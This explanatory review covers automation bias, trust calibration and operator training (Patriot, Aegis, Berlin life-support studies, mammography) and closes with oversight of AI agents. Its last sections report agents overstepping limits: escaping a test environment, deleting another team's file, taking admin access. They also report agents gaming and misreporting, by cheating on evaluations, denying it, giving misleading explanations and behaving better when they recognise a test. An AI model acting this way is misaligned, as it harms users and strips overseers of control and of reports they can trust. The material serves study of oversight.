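The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation beforehand would prevent a fall in trust. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and practised with a malfunction. When a malfunction occurred later, their trust hardly changed (5.75 before and 5.67 after), whereas it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among unprepared participants. The explanation had not significantly lowered trust at the start, but these two groups had only 12 and 11 members, so the experiment could have missed a small fall.

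The researchers did not compare trust with the car's reliability, so a quick recovery in trust is not necessarily a good sign. Returning to the old level is appropriate only if that level already allowed for occasional malfunctions. Every failure also came with a signal. Without one, a driver might not notice the failure and would then have no reason to change her trust.

### Warnings that adapt to the operator's trust

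Most warnings are the same however much the operator trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an AI that changes its responses according to the user's trust. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

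How much people trusted the AI at the start of a problem was closely related to whether they accepted its advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive version gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause before deciding reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

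Such a system would be hard to use at work because it depends on people rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

High trust is sometimes justified. The AI with calibrated confidence was right 71% of the time, so most of its arguments against its own answers were probably against right ones. The arguments could still help because errors were common. If an aid made only 2 errors in 1,000 cases and presented arguments against its answers whenever trust was high, about 998 of every 1,000 arguments would be against right answers, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. To avoid this, the aid would have to consider how doubtful each answer was as well as how much the operator trusted it.

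## Training operators on realistic failures

A system can warn an operator only about failures it detects. When it misses one, she has to notice the problem and take over, perhaps for the first time in her career. Training can give her that first experience safely, but it helps only if the simulated failures resemble those she will meet at work.

### Rote drills and the Patriot missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides its own missiles to targets. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

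Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". He is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned about its automatic mode in 1992. The designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be confused with a threat. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the system's decisions. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles automatically in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust the mode far more than it deserved.

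A misunderstanding about automatic mode led to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But only standby was preventing an automatic launch, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

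Hawley thinks the officer's proposed reprimand was unjustified, because the crews had acted as they were trained to. That training was short and aimed at certifying people for duty. The Army's own inquiry criticised its emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew can perform such a drill perfectly without asking whether the display is right. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved an engagement based on a mistaken identification. The approval requirement did not prevent these engagements because the operators had learned to approve them.

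Hawley recommends giving crews hands-on practice with "tough cases" so they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the shootdowns and taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in later tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

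### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including launching missiles without human input, but the Navy has taught its crews to rely more on their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe how several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. It also says that if crews are short of time and cannot get the correct reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

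In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before.

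The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it does not show exactly what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. A handful of accidents also cannot show which service's approach is safer, since that would require counting all the decisions each got right. But the *Vincennes* case illustrates a limit of teaching scepticism. Unless training also makes a crew better at telling the system's correct outputs from its errors, they will reject more of both.

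### What people learn from a missed alarm

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested a more specific kind of training, in which people experience an aid's failures before relying on it. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two other tasks.

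In the first of these experiments, published in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave some trainees wrong diagnoses and only warned the others that the aid could fail. The trainees given wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid reported no fault.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 23 engineering students whose results they used that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid handled eleven faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

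| | Only warned about failures | Practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Practice greatly reduced errors of omission the first time the aid missed a fault. The second time, the groups hardly differed, because people who had only heard a warning had now experienced a failure too. People seem to learn from their first failure whether it happens in training or on the job, but in training nobody gets hurt. The groups were so small, though, that 18% was only two people.

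Practising with faults that the aid missed did not prevent errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Checking helped people reject the wrong diagnosis, but practising with missed faults had not taught them to check diagnoses.

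A later experiment on a similar simulation found the same problem after a longer delay between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an aid: one was fully reliable, one sometimes missed faults and one sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained on missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The groups began the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but those differences disappeared during the test.

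Practice therefore seems to protect trainees only against the kind of failure they practised. One benefit is that a trainee who has seen an alarm fail does not conclude that everything else is unreliable. Bahner and colleagues point out that Lee and See recommended this functional specificity, although an earlier experiment by Muir and Moray found that distrust could spread from one function to another. The drawback is that training takes more work. A radiologist who has practised finding cancers that the software left unmarked may still recall healthy women for further tests because of its false marks, and would need practice with those too.

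These results also qualify the conclusion, from the 2010 review described earlier, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Consistent with the review, a warning alone did not prevent it. Experiencing a failure did change people's behaviour, but only towards the function that had failed.

### How long one failure is remembered

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared the effects of failures and successes in the same simulation. All 88 participants were engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It later gave everyone a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

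Failures affected trust much more than successes did, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. Trust recovered without a matching decline in checking. Over the longer sessions, people who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Measuring trust alone would have missed this lasting effect on checking.

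The early failure also reduced errors of commission:

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All participants | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The difference between the groups is significant overall, but nearly all of it comes from people who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among people who had seen 20, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasts, and an operator of a reliable system may see thousands of correct outputs between failures.

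The experiment also revealed a problem that more checking would not solve. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the flow had been much too low. They had kept checking without taking in the results, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". These people would pass a training exercise that records only whether someone opened the right display. Asking them what the display shows, and what it should show if the diagnosis is right, would be a better test.

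### Choosing the practice cases

A life-support simulator has a few functions that can fail, whereas an AI system that answers questions or reads images may go wrong in hundreds of ways. Trainers can pick cases from the AI system's documented failure modes or use an algorithm to find the cases that would teach people most.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start from the idea that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. Their method works as follows:

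1. Developers collect cases with known answers and work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right in each.
2. They estimate how people would use the AI without any training.
3. For each possible practice case, the algorithm considers a neighbourhood of similar cases in which the best choice is the same. It calculates how many errors would disappear if a trainee applied the lesson throughout that neighbourhood.
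4. It picks the case and neighbourhood that would remove the most errors, then repeats the calculation for the errors that remain.

Suppose a lesson about blurred scans would prevent 20 errors, one about scans after surgery 12, and one about scans from an old machine 7. The algorithm picks the lesson about blurred scans first. If 8 of the 12 post-surgical errors also involve blurred scans, the lesson about surgery would now prevent only 4 more, so the lesson about the old machine comes next. When every neighbourhood is perfectly consistent and people learn as the model assumes, this procedure prevents at least 63% as many errors as the best possible set of the same number of lessons.

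In the experiment, people answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could let an AI answer instead. The experimenters made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine practice cases. After each, they saw the right answer and two contrasting cases from the same group of similar questions, then wrote down a rule for when to use the AI.

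Only 25 of the 50 trained participants wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was bad at a certain topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad or irrelevant. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on later questions, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though people who can work out the rule may also be better at answering questions. The whole trained group scored 58.2, about the same as an untrained group (57.6) that had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding. Even those who wrote accurate rules often let the AI answer when it was wrong.

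Half the trainees had failed to work out the rule, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write it for them. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people habitually use the AI when they should ignore it, or the reverse. The language model then describes each group based on 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The algorithm searches for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one example, the first description mentioned motorways at night in various weather, and after two revisions it also specified that the roads were free of traffic.

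In each lesson, trainees tried a case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description of the whole group alongside more examples. They repeated any lesson they had got wrong. The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks, with these results:

| | Traffic lights in blurred photographs | Multiple-choice exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
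| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

With the photographs, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, enough for people and the AI together to do better than either alone. A simpler course with practice and feedback but no descriptions of the groups produced no significant gain. With the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. The researchers suggest this was because the AI was so much better than the participants that people had little to add, and because its explanations often revealed when it was unsure.

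Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated this disappointing result. They first asked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern should account for many of the errors and should not include too many correct answers:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

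For the aid in the checking example, unusual cases have a coverage of 40 ÷ 58 = 69% and an error ratio of 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. Ordinary cases have an error ratio of 18 ÷ 882 = 0.02, so a lesson to distrust the aid in ordinary cases would be mostly wrong.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, and if newer ones follow the same trend, a smaller share of their errors will fit a teachable pattern. A lower threshold would make sense where errors have serious consequences.

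Automatic methods had mixed success in finding the known patterns, and the one used in the 2023 experiment was not among the better ones. Judging the teaching by people's final answers was also part of the problem, because someone who correctly distrusts the model on an algebra question may still be unable to answer it. When Stringham and colleagues instead measured how well people could predict the model's errors, teaching had a positive effect. This is stronger evidence that teaching calibrates trust than that it improves decisions. Knowing when the model is likely to be wrong would improve a decision only if the person could get the answer another way, such as by asking a colleague.

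### How many failures to practise

If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a trainee needs about 500 ordinary cases to see ten failures. If trainers raise the proportion of failures to 30%, she needs only about 33. But she may then expect failures at work to be just as common.

Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd shadow at the edge of a scan, appears in 60% of failures and 6% of correct outputs. The sign is ten times as common in failures, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a failure by ten. In training, where 30% of outputs are failures, the odds rise from 30:70 to 300:70. At work, where 2% are failures, they rise from 2:98 to 20:98.

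| | In training | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of a failure when the sign appears | 81% | 17% |
| Chance of a failure when it does not | 15% | 0.9% |

A trainee who learned these chances from her course would reasonably reject most outputs with the sign, even though about five in six of them are correct at work. She would also be too suspicious of outputs without the sign. With the costs in the checking example, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. That means checking every output in training, but only those with the sign at work.

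For 1,000 outputs at work, checking everything costs 1,200, never checking costs 1,000, and checking only the outputs with the sign costs about 591. An operator who keeps checking everything, as she did in training, therefore does worse than one who never checks, even though she has learned to recognise the sign.

The sign means the same thing in both places, and only the background rate of failure differs. Trainers could therefore teach the sign using many failures, then tell trainees the real rate and finish with a long run of cases at that rate. The Berlin experiments cannot show whether this would work, because failures were about as common in their tests as in training. In the study of missed alarms, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test.

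In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagramming tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its outputs. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so participants may have paid more attention to how often the tool failed than to which diagrams it failed on. Training that shows too many failures could therefore lower operators' trust in a system without teaching them when to rely on it.

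### Rare targets and planted tests

After training, operators rarely see failures, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools among other objects, as an airport screener might search a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

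Later experiments by the same group suggested that people had come to require stronger evidence before reporting a target, not that they had become worse at seeing targets. This is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because most doubtful objects are harmless when targets are rare. But it is a poor policy if the target is a bomb. Urging people to be more careful helped little, whereas short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped them keep a suitable threshold afterwards. A refresher with many failures can therefore be useful, because it lowers people's threshold after daily work has raised it.

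Airports mix such practice into the work. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught it. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they otherwise lack and lets managers measure how many threats each person misses.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe studied mammography in a working hospital by slipping 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 examinations in a separate session, where half the women had cancer, and missed only 12%. Tests with many cancers can make radiologists look much better than they are in daily practice.

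A hospital could plant wrong AI outputs in the same way. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 outputs with 20 real errors, and the hospital adds 20 planted ones. If she catches 15 of the planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 53% and 89%, a rough but useful estimate. The planted errors also raise the apparent error rate from 2% to about 4%. The hospital should tell operators in advance that it plants errors and show them afterwards which ones were planted, or they will count those errors against the AI. The software must also remove each planted error as soon as the operator responds, so that it cannot affect a patient.

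Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are crude, or the same few keep appearing, operators will learn to recognise the tests. Practising on one kind of failure protects operators only against that kind, so a hospital that plants only missing marks cannot assume its radiologists will catch false ones.

### Pilots and surprise

Airlines have long used simulators to train pilots for rare failures. After a commuter aircraft stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration required US airlines to train pilots by March 2019 to recover from full stalls and other upsets, which are unintended and potentially dangerous orientations or speeds. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had never practised manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

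Simulator sessions can become rote drills because pilots know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they had to practise regularly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned the responses but had little practice in recognising when to use them.

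Unpredictable practice may help operators handle surprises. In a 2018 simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots varied problems in an unpredictable order and another group a predictable course. The pilots with unpredictable training did better when a new problem surprised them. Each group had only ten pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the finding fits Hawley's complaint about Patriot drills and is easy to act on.

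Hawley argues that the most extreme situations, where a skilled human matters most, are also the hardest to simulate. Frequent refresher training cannot fully solve this problem, and the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

Car drivers usually get no simulator training. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposed training some drivers only on routine situations and others on situations that included ice, near-collisions and failures of the driver-assistance system. Both groups would return after about a month and face familiar and new situations. This design would test whether the benefit of training lasts and whether it transfers to failures the drivers had not practised, two questions the Berlin experiments leave open.

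### Cadets and doctors

Most of these experiments used students or online workers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who learn about AI as part of their education, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

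In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source of the advice was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. The cadets' reliance therefore had better resolution, although the well-tested source was no more accurate than the other in this experiment.

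Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). But these figures seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who kept it, so they are a poor measure of under-reliance.

None of this proves that training made the difference. The cadets chose a military career and the academy selected them. They did much better than the public in the practice rounds, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. A fair test of their training would compare cadets before and after it, or assign some of them to receive it later.

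The evidence on doctors is discouraging, but it concerns training in how AI models work rather than exposure to their mistakes. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias when doctors made diagnoses with a language model, though it might have reduced it. The Berlin experiments suggest that experiencing a system's mistakes is what changes behaviour.

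Researchers could easily adapt the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to test this idea. In the original, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Researchers could make two of them wrong for half the readers, reveal the right answer after each suggestion, and count how many of the later wrong suggestions each group accepted.

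## Trust in AI agents that carry out long tasks

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many actions, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug in a website and return an hour later to a finished change and a short summary. She hasn't seen most of the steps, so she may not know if an early mistake spoiled later work, and it may be weeks before she learns whether the fix was sound.

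### Reliability over many steps

If each step is right with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of its 100-step tasks without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. Someone who watched each agent take 100 steps could easily fail to tell them apart, because she would expect to see one error from the first and would probably see none from the second.

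The steps in a real task are not independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors in the other tasks. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but about 90% of its 100-step tasks have no errors. The operator of such an agent should check early whether it has understood what she wants.

Agents can also repair their errors. When a program fails to run, for example, the agent can use the error message to correct it and try again. If the agent with 99% reliability per step and independent errors fixes 80% of them, about 82% of its 100-step tasks end with no error left. Because clustering and repair of errors affect the success rate so much, an operator learns more from an agent's record on whole tasks than from multiplying the reliability of single steps.

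The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work it takes to repair. If an error is equally likely at any of 100 steps and the operator reviews the work only at the end, an average of about 50 steps will have followed it. Reviewing every 20 steps cuts that to about 10. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action notifies the operator but gives them no control.

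### What a confidence score should refer to

For an agent, "95% confident" could refer to its latest step, to the whole task or to whether it has stayed within what the operator authorised.

Each step of a long task can have a high reliability score even when the finished task is likely to contain an error. Suppose the agent with 99% reliability per step and no repairs carries out 100 steps, and any error ruins the result, causing a loss of 50. Checking one step costs 1. If the check catches 80% of errors, it prevents an expected loss of at most 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4, so an operator who goes by the step scores will check nothing. But the finished task has a 63% chance of containing an error, so a full review that catches 80% of faulty results saves about 0.63 × 0.8 × 50 = 25 on average. With a score for the whole task, the operator could see that a review costing less than 25 is worthwhile,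 and then use the step scores to decide where to look first.

An agent can also finish a task by doing something it had no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A 99% confidence score for freeing the space could have been perfectly calibrated, but the operator also needed a separate estimate of whether the deletion was authorised before the agent deleted the file.

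Instructions for a long task rarely cover every question that comes up, so agents fill the gaps with assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated monitors. These monitors look for important choices an agent made without telling the user, and for the evidence the user would need to check those choices.

### Failures of conduct

An agent that writes faulty code because the problem is too hard has failed in ability, while one that alters the test so that the faulty code passes, or reports running a test it never ran, has failed in conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls one group of conduct failures cheating, which means reaching a goal through an action that is against the rules or outside the scope of the task.

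AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so an operator cannot infer from an agent's ability how likely it is to cheat. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

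Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The models also often did not mention the cheating in the reasoning they wrote while working.

Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its tasks, admits it half the time when asked and never confesses falsely. If it denies cheating, the chance that it cheated falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or about 5%. The operator learns much less from the denial than she would from an independent check. An agent usually has no part in hiding a failure of ability, but when the failure is one of conduct, such as cheating, the process that produced it may also have shaped the agent's report.

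An agent's explanation of its work can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher skimming runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader look mistaken, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in them differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solution was doing.

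The agent's log, an automatic record of its actions, is better evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

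### Published cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public source of evidence about conduct. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the rates, including several from Faisal's account:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
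| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so trusting all of a developer's models equally would be a mistake. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take over an agent.

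Small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is uncertain whether Opus 5.5 ranks above or below Gemini 4 Neon, but its ranking relative to Grok 4.7 is clear.

The rates also don't predict how often agents will cheat in daily use, because many ordinary tasks offer no tempting shortcut. If 50 of an operator's 1,000 tasks were as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, then at the tested rates Fable 5.2 would cheat in about 2 of those 50 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 31. These counts rise in proportion to the number of tempting tasks, which the operator would have to estimate from her own logs.

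Models may behave better when they recognise a test. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a few days on this, used one task, and calls the result very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's tests and cheated less by the same factor, the 2 cases in the example would become about 10.

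Measured cheating rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. On another benchmark that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them the same rate. An operator can reasonably use published rates to avoid the worst models, then test the rest on tasks like her own.

### Published incidents

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

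In September OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they included models that hid mistakes. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An operator who relied on published incidents over the summer would have missed some of the most serious ones.

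Anthropic has described three agent actions that an automated check blocked inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the third, an agent asked to arrange read-only access to billing records chose a role with full administrative control.

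These reports can show which conditions to list in failure-mode entries like those described earlier. The agent whose upload failed and the model given AISI's impossible task both looked for a forbidden method after the permitted one was blocked. An operator could therefore have an agent stop and ask whenever it cannot proceed as instructed.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users and rates 121 of them as severe. Like the incident logs discussed earlier, these reports cannot show whether severe incidents happen once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million.

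### Permission requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This should let the operator stop a bad action in time, but she may have to answer hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests. That figure alone does not show over-reliance, since most of the requested actions are probably safe.

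Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so requiring both approvals would have blocked just 943. A second reviewer adds little when, as here, both reviewers mostly miss the same commands.

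In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users, replacing most permission requests. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These factors are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the people compared were doing the same job in the same setting.

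People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so the higher rate is not evidence that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

### Reviewing finished work

An operator who does not approve each step can still review the result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed its output. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This offers little protection against cheating, since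 an agent may have found a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but these checks often could not have exposed the defect, and participants sometimes misread the evidence. Their confidence had poor resolution, since it stayed about the same across tasks while the share of defects they found varied greatly.

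A full record of the agent's actions does not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a display the researchers designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In the example of the 100-step task, a review that catches 80% of faulty results is worth about 25, and one that catches 20% is worth about 6. If the weaker review also makes the operator more confident, she may skip other checks.

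### The case that agents erode oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these difficulties will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about unused skills to people who supervise agents, who do less of the work themselves and so lose practice in the judgement that supervision requires. Newcomers may never acquire that judgement. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them.

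They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the agents' actions. A tired user approves a fluent, confident summary without examining it. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour outputs that are easy to approve, and users will then examine them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

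| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
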